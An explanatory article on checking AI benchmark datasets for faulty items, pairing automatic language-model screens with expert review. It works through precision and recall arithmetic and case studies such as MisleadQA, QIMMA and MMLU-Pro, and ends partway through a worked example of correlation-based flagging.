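# Checking benchmark datasets with language models and expert reviewers

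## What a faulty benchmark item is and how two-stage checking works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be hard for the strongest models. Developers report scores on such benchmarks when they release a model, and at least one, OpenAI, also uses benchmark results in its safety decisions.

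A benchmark score means little unless the questions have correct answers and the marking accepts them. Benchmarks often fail to meet these conditions, and a few faulty questions can change a ranking. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards. Strong models answer nearly all the valid questions correctly, so the invalid ones can determine their order.

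### The parts of an item and how each can fail

An item is one question or task and whatever is needed to score it. A multiple-choice item has a question, a list of options and an answer key, which is the answer that earns the mark. A grader, which is a program or sometimes a language model, compares the response with the key. In a programming task, the key is a reference solution and the grader is usually a set of tests that the submitted code must pass.

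Any of these parts can be wrong. The examples below are invented.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" Key: 4 | Someone who counts both ends gets 5 |
| Wrong key | "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?" Key: Venus | The answer is Mercury |
| Missing information | "A train leaves at noon and travels 240 km. What is its average speed?" Key: 80 km/h | The item gives no arrival time |
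| More than one correct option | "Which of these numbers is prime?" Options: 4, 7, 9, 11. Key: 7 | 11 is prime too |
| Grader rejects a correct answer | "What is 3 divided by 6?" Key: 0.5 | The grader gives "1/2" no credit |
| Breach of a format rule | The benchmark's rules require numerical options in ascending order; the item lists 12, 3, 30, 7 | The item is answerable but breaks the rule |

Real items fail in much the same ways, often for mundane reasons. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports an econometrics question in MMLU that begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but does not include that equation. Truong and colleagues describe a Thai grammar question whose correct option had changed from seven to three, probably because scanning software confused two similar Thai numerals.

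The format rule differs from the others because breaking it may do no harm. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses 19 item-writing rules from education. One of them advises against "none of the above" as an option, yet some benchmarks include that option to test whether a model will abstain. Even having two correct answers is a fault only in an item that asks for one. Moore and Diana (2026) point out in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* that the same item would be fine if the instructions were to select all that apply. Whether an item is faulty therefore depends on the benchmark's criteria, the written rules its items must satisfy, and a reviewer needs those rules before starting.

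A count of faulty items is therefore hard to interpret without the list of faults it covers. Gema and colleagues use five types of error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use 19 in *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, and ten of those concern the worked solution that accompanies the answer. For GSM8K, for example, the 5% figure covers ambiguous questions and wrong keys. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults when they examined 100 GSM8K questions, and found about 30 invalid, some 28 of them because of grading. The grader, from a widely used public leaderboard, accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong.

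### What reading an item can reveal

A careful reader can spot some faults in a benchmark item without knowing the answer, such as a reference to a missing table, a badly ordered list of options or a sentence with two meanings. But they have to solve the problem or look up the answer to find a wrong answer key.

Missing assumptions are often easy to overlook when reading an item but become apparent when solving it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. In one item, the task was to find the lowest energy of a well-known model of a magnet. The item looked complete, but physicists write that model in two conventions whose energies differ by a factor of four, and the item did not specify which one it used. A reader could easily miss this, but someone doing the calculation would notice because they have to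 choose a convention. The reviewer fixed the item by writing out the formula.

Grading faults are even harder to see, because the question and the key can both be free of errors. Another problem in the same audit asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. The key was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball, and the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The two are equal, but the grader gave the answer zero. Finding such a fault requires actual responses and the marks they received, which is why Truong and colleagues describe grading faults as taking more resources to detect than the others.

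In programming tasks, whether a reader can spot a fault depends on which files they read. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls its function anything else fails. A reader can't detect this mismatch from the description alone, but can easily see it by reading the tests as well. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an auditing tool built around such comparisons. It gives a language model the instruction, reference program, evaluation script and description of the computing environment together, and prompts it to find conflicts. In one task, the instruction specified a chemical notation for molecules, while the script checked for drug names.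 Other faults appear only when code is run. For example, a numerical tolerance may look reasonable until a correct output fails because its rows are in a different order.

Faults outside the question text are common enough to matter. Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark's questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. These counts don't show how many items are faulty overall, because on four of the six benchmarks the auditors looked only at questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt. They had no count of grader errors for the other two.

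Graders can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grader that required an exact match with the reference answer. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which required only that one text contain the other, reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. Where the grader scores free text against a list of requirements, the list itself may be faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which covers medical benchmarks, identifies failure modes that include requirements stricter than the question and lists that a respondent can game. Leniency is probably easier to overlook than strictness, because people may investigate a puzzling failure but have less reason to check an answer marked correct.

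### Why checking has two stages

Having experts read every question to find the faulty ones takes a lot of time and a wide range of expertise. At fifteen minutes a question, one pass over MMLU would take 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and no single person is competent in all 57 subjects. OpenAI did arrange a large review in 2024 for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real problem reports in open-source software. Three experts independently read each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of 5,097 readings, and the review produced a set of 500 tasks. In narrow fields, experts may not be available. Ansari and colleagues could cover only 56 of the 70 problems in one research-level physics benchmark.

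Model time is much easier to buy than expert time. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not." Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with five models for under $15, or less than 30 cents a task.

Two-stage checking starts with a cheap automatic check, called the screen, that runs over every item and flags the suspicious ones. The screen can be a simple program that looks for badly ordered options, or a language model that reads each item against the criteria. It can also flag items where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Experts then adjudicate by examining each flagged item and deciding whether to keep it, revise it, remove it or mark it uncertain.

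OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage check of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the task materials before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. Ye and colleagues checked a benchmark of medical risk scores in a similar way. Models first audited all 1,047 test answers, then recalculated them without seeing the originals. Physicians worked through 50 of the cases where the original and recalculated answers differed most.

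After expert review and repair, Zhai and colleagues still classed 689 of the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam as "uncertain". They published these items separately, noting the expertise needed to settle each one.

Adjudication is necessary because a flag is only a suspicion. The researchers behind *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the keys turned out to be wrong. The other questions with almost no correct answers were hard, or depended on an image, or referred to another question in the exam. (The last kind is arguably a fault too, though not in the key.)

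### Measuring a screen

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and 600 of them are faulty. A screen catches 80% of the faulty items but also flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 480 | 940 | 1,420 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,460 | 8,580 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are faulty before any check, here 6%, which is close to the 6.49% that Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty items that the screen flags, here 480 of 600, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 480 of 1,420, or 34%. The 940 sound items that the screen flagged are false positives, and the 120 faulty items it did not flag are misses.

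So about two in three flags are wrong, even though the screen does not flag nine in ten of the sound items, because sound items far outnumber faulty ones. Screening still saves the experts a lot of reading, since they check 1,420 items instead of 10,000 and find most of the faults.

The residual error rate is the share of items still faulty after checking. Of the 8,580 unflagged items, 120 are faulty, or 1.4%. If the experts judge every flag correctly and repair all 480 faulty items that were flagged, the rate for the whole benchmark is 1.2%. Experts also make mistakes, so in practice the rate would be somewhat higher.

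Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 items are faulty, and the screen is exactly as good as before. It catches 80 of them and flags 990 of the 9,900 sound items. Precision drops to 80 in 1,070, or 7.5%. The experts' workload has fallen by only a quarter, but they now read about thirteen items for each fault they find, where previously they read three. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and a share $f$ of sound items flagged by mistake,

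$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Precision measured on one benchmark therefore does not carry over to another with a different base rate of faulty questions. Moore and Diana report a case from clinical pharmacology in which a check flagged a question for review if two models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Recall was 35.3%, precision was 54.6%, and the check left 92.9% of the sound questions unflagged. Those rates fit a set of 87 questions, 17 of them faulty, in which six of the check's eleven flags were right. At a base rate of 6% instead of roughly 20%, the same check would have a precision of about 24%.

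Accuracy, the share of all items that a screen classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The screen in the first example classifies 8,940 of 10,000 items correctly, or 89.4%. A screen that never flags anything would classify 9,400 correctly, or 94%. Moore and Diana find the same problem in published results. One tool for detecting writing flaws reached 94.13% accuracy over 5,149 decisions, but human reviewers had marked only 356 flaws, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 93.09%.

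Some screens rank items from most to least suspicious, and reviewers choose the cut-off. Truong and colleagues evaluate these screens with precision@k, the share of the top $k$ items that are really faulty. This measure suits a team that knows it has time to review, say, fifty items. Recall is harder to establish for any screen, because it requires knowing the total number of faults, including those that nobody has found.

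### Four views of how to divide the work

There are four main views on how much of this work should go to models and how much to experts:

1. A language model should check every item against written criteria, and experts should decide each flag.
2. Models' answers should show which items to check, through disagreement with the key or unusual patterns across many models.
3. Experts should read every item, because a screen cannot be trusted to find the faults that matter.
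4. Models should settle most items themselves and pass only the remainder to experts.

The disagreement is mainly about how often flags are right, how many faults the screens miss, and whether those missed faults can be counted. It is also about whether screening by models biases a benchmark in the models' favour, and how to organise expert review so that its verdicts are more trustworthy than the flags.

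## First view: a model checks every item against written criteria and experts decide each flag

People who check thousands of questions get tired, and two people rarely apply a rule in exactly the same way. In the first view, a language model therefore checks the questions against a fixed list of criteria, and experts decide on each flag it raises.

Written criteria make a flag quick to check. If the model flags an item for having two correct options, B and D, an expert can go straight to those options instead of working through the whole item to find the problem. Because the model can't change anything itself, a false positive wastes some of the expert's time but doesn't damage the benchmark, so a team can let the model flag items generously.

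Criteria can also catch faults that don't show up in models' answers. If a question gives away its own answer, strong models will all get it right, so comparing their answers with the key won't reveal the fault, but a rule against leaked answers can still catch it.

The weak point of this approach is that nobody reads the items the model passes. If an item has a fault that no criterion covers, the model will probably pass it.

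### Turning guidelines into criteria

Benchmark authors often start with guidelines for question writers, such as "Questions should be clear and have one defensible answer." This guideline is hard to test because it combines two requirements and does not define "clear". It could be split into three criteria: the item includes everything the question refers to, the question has only one reasonable reading, and no option other than the key is correct.

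*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives similar advice for rubrics that grade open-ended answers. Each criterion should cover one aspect, be either true or false, and contain all the information needed to apply it. For example, "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is a bad criterion because the grader has to supply the city, so it should be "Mentions that the capital city of Canada is Ottawa".

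Literature reviews in which models screen papers against inclusion rules provide some evidence on how wording affects agreement. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measures how far models agree on each rule, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.259 on a rule about papers that "do not fully or partly focus" on a topic, but 0.876 on a rule with the equally vague phrase "important part of the study". A long rule that combined several conditions scored 0.663, higher than some short ones. Agreement also depends on which papers the models are screening. It is therefore hard to tell from the wording alone which criteria will cause trouble, so it makes sense to try them on a small batch of items first. Splitting up a long criterion is useful mainly because a flag then shows which condition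 failed.

Criteria also need exceptions. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) told their models not to penalise dialect words, which a strict reader of standard Arabic might count as spelling mistakes. In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether models can predict how fictional characters would behave. Much of their screening guideline explains what the model should not flag, such as options that differ only in length. Examples can help as well. *BenchMarker* has a separate prompt for each of its 19 rules, and each prompt includes three flawed questions and three sound ones.

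### Running scripts and choosing what the model sees

Some criteria need no judgement, and a script should check those before any model does. Scripts can find duplicate items, empty answer fields and numbers out of order, and they give the same result every time. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes this division of work for a revised Korean exam benchmark. A text-overlap rule finds questions that contain their own answers, and GPT-4o helps label questions that are unclear or lack context.

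The team then has to decide what to show the model. A model can't check an answer key without seeing it, but seeing the key may make the model more likely to accept it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, the model had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second model reviewer had to defend the published key, and 125 of the 136 flags remained after that review. No expert ruled on those flags, so the audit isn't an example of the first view, but a team with experts could use the same steps.

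A model given source documents can check facts against them instead of relying on what it learned in training. Sample answers can expose faults in the grader, so Truong and colleagues give their model the question, the answer key and responses from several other models.

It is less clear whether to show the model how the authors built an item. Their notes may explain an odd-looking question, but they may also make a poor question look reasonable. Peng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer key, the character's profile and the memories behind each question. It approved all 673 questions, but it was partly checking its own work, because it had also written those memories and chosen the wrong answers offered as options.

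A separate team of experts answered 176 of the questions without seeing the key. All three experts chose the keyed option on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert upheld every key. The screen therefore seems to have been right about the keys, but the experts found no bad questions in their sample, so the result doesn't show that the screen would have flagged one.

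### From a verdict to a human decision

A useful screen lets the model answer "uncertain" as well as "pass" or "fail", and requires a reason. Peng and colleagues required the model to identify the affected options, quote a short excerpt as evidence and suggest what a human reviewer should do. They did not allow it to rewrite an option or change the key. Items marked "flag" or "uncertain" went to human review. Including the uncertain items gives reviewers more to read, but the model may answer "uncertain" because the item leaves something out.

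Reviewers need outside sources as well as the model's report. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on magnetic resonance imaging, used nine rounds of AI-assisted screening, followed by a review of the questions against their primary sources. It left one question on eye safety out of the reported results until the question could be confirmed against current radiology guidance.

Peng and colleagues' reviewers could keep, revise, rebuild or remove an item. Any item they edited had to go through the whole screen again, which is sensible because a repair can introduce a new fault, for example when a replacement option turns out to be correct.

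Some teams relax the rule that only people may change or remove an item. Peng and colleagues did so for the 11,000 short memories that support their questions. The first automatic check passed 8,991 of them, and another 1,935 passed after automatic rewriting. The remaining 74 went to the experts, who revised 71 and judged the other three flags to be false positives.

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, goes further by automatically rejecting any question that a model rates as moderate or high risk. Experts see only the rest. Discarding a sound question does little harm here, because a model wrote the questions and can write more. It would do more harm in an established benchmark, where the rejected items might be the hard or unusual ones that make the test useful.

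### MisleadQA: 1,100 candidates and 266 flags

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, describe a full check of this kind and report what the human reviewer decided. Their benchmark tests whether misleading text can make a model abandon an answer it knows. One candidate question asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997, which was 4.25 dollars an hour. The item includes three passages:

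- a correct passage, which gives the 1997 rate as 4.25 dollars;
- a false passage, which gives the 1997 rate as 5.15 dollars;
- an off-target passage, which truthfully gives 5.15 dollars as the rate a year later.

The item has five options, and the last is always "Insufficient information".

The authors built 1,100 candidates from four sources. Scripts checked that each item was complete, that its options were distinct, and that neither the right answer nor the misleading one appeared in the question. The scripts also confirmed that the false passage differed from the correct one only where the authors had swapped the answer. No candidate failed these checks.

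GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every candidate on six criteria:

1. The sources support the correct passage, the off-target passage and the two remaining wrong options.
2. The question and passages state which date, place or entity they concern, and the question doesn't reveal an answer.
3. The off-target passage differs from the correct one in exactly one respect, such as the year.
4. Exactly one of the first four options is correct.
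5. The false passage changes only the answer and is still grammatical.
6. The two remaining options are wrong for this question, are of the same type as the right answer, and do not appear in the question or passages.

Several of these criteria combine conditions, so the reviewer had to rely on the model's short reason to see which one had failed. The models could answer pass, fail or uncertain, but only a fail counted as a flag. Astra had helped word some of the passages, and the authors ran it in a fresh session with no record of how they had built the items. Opus had not helped build them.

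Astra flagged 118 items and Opus flagged 239. They had 91 flags in common, so 118 + 239 − 91 = 266 items went to the reviewer.

| Source | Candidates | Astra | Opus | Both | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FRED (minimum-wage records) | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SituatedQA (answers depend on time or place) | 400 | 38 | 162 | 32 | 168 |
| AmbigDocs (entities that share a name) | 200 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
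| CondAmbigQA (answers depend on a condition) | 100 | 72 | 62 | 59 | 75 |
| Total | 1,100 | 118 | 239 | 91 | 266 |

The model flagged none of the 400 items from FRED, an economic database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. The passages were made by filling fixed templates with the database's records. Each record gives one rate for one state on one date, so there is a single right answer. Changing the year leaves everything else the same, and replacing one number with another can't make a sentence ungrammatical. The templates therefore ensure that the items meet most of the criteria.

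Still, this is weaker evidence than 400 separate passes would be. Items from the same template share their wording, so a flaw in that wording could affect hundreds of them. A model that missed the flaw in one item would probably miss it in the others.

Errors are more likely in items from the other sources. SituatedQA consists of natural questions, and its original answer labels were not enough, so Wang and colleagues had to verify each answer against archived text or records. CondAmbigQA items depend on conditions that are hard to vary one at a time. One candidate question is about when a Star Wars film came out as a digital download, and its misleading answer is the date of the Blu-ray and DVD release. The reviewer excluded another item in which both the release format and the geographic market had changed.

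The reviewer kept 155 of the 266 flagged items and acted on the other 111 (about 42%), excluding 64, marking 44 for revision and marking 3 for further verification. Of the 64 exclusions, 62 involved problems with the pair of conditions.

The share of flags that led to a removal varies a lot by source. The models flagged 191 of the 1,000 candidates from the three main sources, but only 41 of the 1,000 were eventually removed, so at most about one flag in five led to a removal. For CondAmbigQA, the models flagged 75 of the 100 candidates, and 75 were removed. Again, a higher base rate of faulty items makes the flags more precise.

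A later review withheld from the benchmark all 44 items marked for revision, the 3 that needed verification, and 3 condition items that the reviewer had at first retained. Two more candidates were missing from the final release, which has 959 main items and a supplement of 25 condition items.

It isn't clear why Opus flagged more than four times as many SituatedQA items as Astra. Astra may have been less likely to flag wording it had helped to produce, or Opus may have applied one of the criteria more strictly. Knowing how many of each model's flags the reviewer upheld would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

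At this stage, 834 candidates had passed without human review of the screen's verdict. Wang and colleagues later audited 150 of the 959 main items, sampling from every source. Two annotators, drawn from a group of six who had not helped build the items, read each item independently. For 149 items, both annotators passed the item. In the remaining item, the question named Jamie Elliott while the passages named James Harry Elliott. The two annotators disagreed about whether this was a fault, and a third confirmed that it was.

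One fault in 150 is a good result, although the true fault rate could be nearly 4%. The audit was also narrower than the screen. Annotators checked whether each passage supported the intended answer, and whether the off-target and false passages differed from the correct one only as intended. They did not fully assess the other wrong options, and they took the source facts as given, so they would have passed an answer that came from a mistaken source.

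### QIMMA: ten criteria and a total score

AlQadi and colleagues apply a similar check to a much larger collection. Their leaderboard for Arabic language models, QIMMA, draws on existing benchmarks with about 52,000 items. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each question-and-answer item 0 or 1 on ten criteria. Three criteria cover the text (readability, spelling and grammar), and two cover whether the question is clear and complete. The other five cover the quality of the answer, whether it fits the question, factual accuracy, terminology and coherence.

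An item went to native Arabic speakers if either model scored it below 7 out of 10 or if the two models disagreed significantly.

| Benchmark | Subject | Kept | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ArabicMMLU | School and general knowledge | 13,727 | 436 | 3.1% |
| MizanQA | Moroccan law | 1,728 | 41 | 2.3% |
| PalmX | Islamic and general culture | 2,976 | 25 | 0.8% |
| MedAraBench | Medicine | 4,927 | 33 | 0.7% |
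| FannOrFlop | Poetry | 6,941 | 43 | 0.6% |
| ArabCulture | Cultural commonsense | 3,475 | 7 | 0.2% |
| MedArabiQ | Medicine | 499 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 3LM STEM | Science and mathematics | 2,608 | 1 | 0.04% |
| GAT | Aptitude test | 13,985 | 1 | 0.01% |
| AraTrust | Trust and safety | 522 | 0 | 0% |
| AraDiCE-Culture | Regional culture | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| ArabLegalQA | Saudi law | 79 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 51,647 | 588 | 1.1% |

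ArabicMMLU accounts for about three-quarters of the discarded items. The faults were spread very unevenly across its subjects, and in some the reviewers discarded more than 80% of the questions. AlQadi and colleagues think the cause is how the benchmark's makers processed the source material, rather than the subjects themselves.

The reasons for discarding items differed between benchmarks. MizanQA contained many duplicates, which a model can't detect when it checks one item at a time. In FannOrFlop, some reference answers broke the benchmark's output rules for models. Some ArabCulture questions treated a stereotype about a whole nation or gender as the correct answer. None of the ten criteria mentions stereotypes, so this standard probably came from the human reviewers, who could apply it only to the items that reached them.

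Using a total score has a serious drawback, because a well-written question with the wrong key can go unflagged. Such a question should fail the criterion on whether the answer fits the question, and perhaps those on factual accuracy and coherence. Even if it failed all three, it would score 7 out of 10, which is not below the threshold, so it would reach a reviewer only if the two models disagreed enough. The instructions also tell the models to award the point for factual accuracy when unsure, which makes such a miss more likely.

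Unreadable text, by contrast, always leads to review. An item that fails on readability automatically gets 0 on six other criteria, so it can't score more than 3. The scoring rule is much better at catching damaged text than wrong answer keys, even though a casual reader is less likely to spot a wrong key. One fix would be to review every item that fails the criterion on whether the answer fits the question, whatever its total score. MisleadQA avoids the problem by sending an item to review if it fails any single criterion.

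AlQadi and colleagues report how many items they discarded but not how many the models flagged, so readers cannot calculate how often the flags were right or how much reading the screen saved. The low discard rates may mean that most of these benchmarks have few faults, or that the threshold let many faults through.

### Combining models and prompts

When two models screen the same items, a team can review whatever either model flags or only what both flag. Suppose each model catches 60% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either model is enough, they catch $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ of the faulty items but wrongly flag 19% of the sound ones. If both must flag an item, they catch only 36% of the faulty items but wrongly flag just 1% of the sound ones. If 6% of the items are faulty, precision is about 22% under the either-model rule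 and 70% under the both-model rule.

In practice, models' errors are often far from independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several models as graders of essays, chatbot replies and other responses. On the wrong verdicts in which a small classifier called Jev was most confident, language models from three other companies gave the same verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. If the same is true when models check benchmark items, a second model adds less recall than the calculation suggests, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a real fault.

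Even so, a second model can find many problems. Under a both-model rule, the reviewer would have checked 91 items in MisleadQA instead of 266. But the reviewer excluded or held back 111 of the flagged items, so the both-model rule would have missed at least 20 of them. It would also have flagged nothing in AmbigDocs, where the two models never flagged the same item. If experts will check every flag anyway and have time for the extra reading, the either-model rule seems better.

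QIMMA also uses disagreement between models as a reason for review. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, offers some support for this. Three models and three financial analysts judged the same 4,052 cases. The analysts disagreed among themselves in 17% of the cases where the models were unanimous and 60% of the cases where the models were split. Model disagreement is therefore a useful extra signal, but a screen that relied on it alone would have missed 569 of the 940 cases that divided the analysts, because the models were unanimous on them.

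Another option is to run the same model several times. Ye and colleagues ran five copies of their auditor on each of the 1,047 medical calculations and flagged the 279 that at least four copies marked as suspicious. This removes some of the random variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

A model can check all the criteria in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. The usual argument for separate prompts is the halo effect, in which a judge's opinion of one feature affects their marks for the others. For example, a spelling mistake might make a model harsher about the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with both methods. They also found that although separate prompts require many more requests, the cost rises much less than the number of requests does. MisleadQA, QIMMA and HEART-Bench all put their criteria in one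 prompt, which seems a reasonable default. Separate prompts make more sense when each rule needs its own definition and examples, as in *BenchMarker*.

### An early version: MMLU-Pro

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did an early check of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. They had used GPT-4 Turbo to expand questions from four options to ten, which made guessing harder but risked adding "wrong" options that were actually right.

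In this case, experts first checked the answers and removed questions that were unsuitable or lacked information. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for options that might be correct despite being marked wrong, and experts reviewed the ones it identified. The whole review found 844 incorrect answers, 1,263 bad questions and 2,266 correct options marked as wrong. The experts removed those options, which is one reason 17% of the questions have fewer than ten.

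The prompt gave Gemini no criteria and only told it to answer the question, so the screen worked more like those of the second view, which use models' answers to pick out suspicious items. The screen also missed some faults. *BenchMarker* examined MMLU-Pro in 2026 and found that the model-written options had introduced implausible choices and questions with more than one correct answer.

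## Second view: let models' answers show which items to check

An item can look sound and still have the wrong answer key, and a reviewer may have to solve the problem to notice. The second view is that models' existing answers can show which items to check. If the key is wrong, the strongest models will tend to be marked wrong while some weaker ones are marked right, and this pattern shows up in the scores.

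This approach can flag a faulty item even if nobody has written a criterion for its fault. It also gives every item a score, so the experts can start with the most suspicious items. If a public leaderboard already holds the models' answers, the screening takes almost no extra work or computing. However, the experts can't tell from the score whether an item is actually faulty or what the fault is.

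### The precursor: classifiers and mislabelled pictures

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. The labels in these datasets serve as the answer key. In ImageNet, for example, each photograph is labelled with the object it shows.

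For each example, a classifier estimated the probability of every possible label. The classifier had not trained on the example's given label, so it couldn't simply repeat that label. Confident learning then estimated how many labels in the dataset were wrong, allowing for some mix-ups being more likely than others (a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player"). If the estimate was 500 wrong labels, Northcutt and his co-authors flagged the 500 examples with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the probability of the most likely other label. A picture with a probability of 0.05 for its given label and 0.90 for another has a margin of −0.85.

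Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example and reported whether they saw the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers saw it.

| Dataset | Content | Flags checked | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
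| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the share varied between datasets. Differences in how common errors are explain some of this variation, since almost every label in MNIST is right. They can't explain all of it, because the newsgroup posts and sound clips also had few confirmed errors, yet nearly nine in ten of their flags were correct.

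Many false positives were unusual examples with correct labels, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from a cockpit. The classifier's suggested replacement was often no better than the original label. A majority of workers chose the suggestion for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. For the rest, they saw both objects or neither, or could not agree. The classifier's disagreements with the labels were therefore more useful for finding doubtful labels than for correcting them.

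### Disagreement flags and "platinum" benchmarks

Language models can answer most benchmarks without being trained on them, which makes this kind of screen much simpler. In the basic version, several models answer every item, and a script flags each item where most of the models give the same answer and it differs from the key.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to produce what they call platinum versions, with as few wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions as possible. According to Truong and colleagues, Vendrow's team chose which questions to inspect by how much models' predictions varied. Leading models still failed some primary-school word problems in the cleaned versions, and those failures would have been hard to tell from faults in the questions in the originals.

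The platinum edition of GSM8K also gave later researchers a list of known faults against which to test other screens. In the sample that Truong and colleagues used, it marks 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. (That is nearly 9%, although the same paper puts GSM8K's error rate at about 5%.)

If 60 of 100 models miss a question, its answer key may be wrong, or the question may just be hard. Counting votes doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to know which 60 models missed it.

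### Why a negative correlation is suspicious

Truong and colleagues turn this intuition into a statistical test. They start with a response matrix that has a row for each model and a column for each item. Each entry is 1 if the model's answer was marked correct and 0 otherwise. They then adopt an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score contains all the information its answers provide about its ability.

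Suppose two models both score 70 out of 100, but one got question 8 right and question 9 wrong, and the other did the reverse. If only the total matters, this difference must reveal nothing about which model is better. That can be true only if question 8 is harder or easier than question 9 by the same amount for models of every ability. Truong and colleagues show that the chance of a correct answer must then follow a formula known as the Rasch model:

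$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $z_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$. On any item, a more able model is more likely to answer correctly.

The derivation also assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent once its ability is fixed. Ability is then the only thing that links two items. Writing $p_j(\theta)$ for the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers item $j$ correctly, the covariance between items $j$ and $k$ across models is

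$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,X_k)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(p_j(\theta),p_k(\theta)\big)\ge 0.$$

The covariance between two items can't be negative, because a model's chance of answering each one correctly rises with ability. An item's covariance with the total score is the sum of its covariances with all the other items plus its own variance, so it should be positive too. If an item's correlations with the others are negative on average, either the chance of answering it correctly doesn't rise with ability or another assumption is false.

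A small invented example shows how this works. Six models, from the strongest (A) to the weakest (F), answer five questions:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
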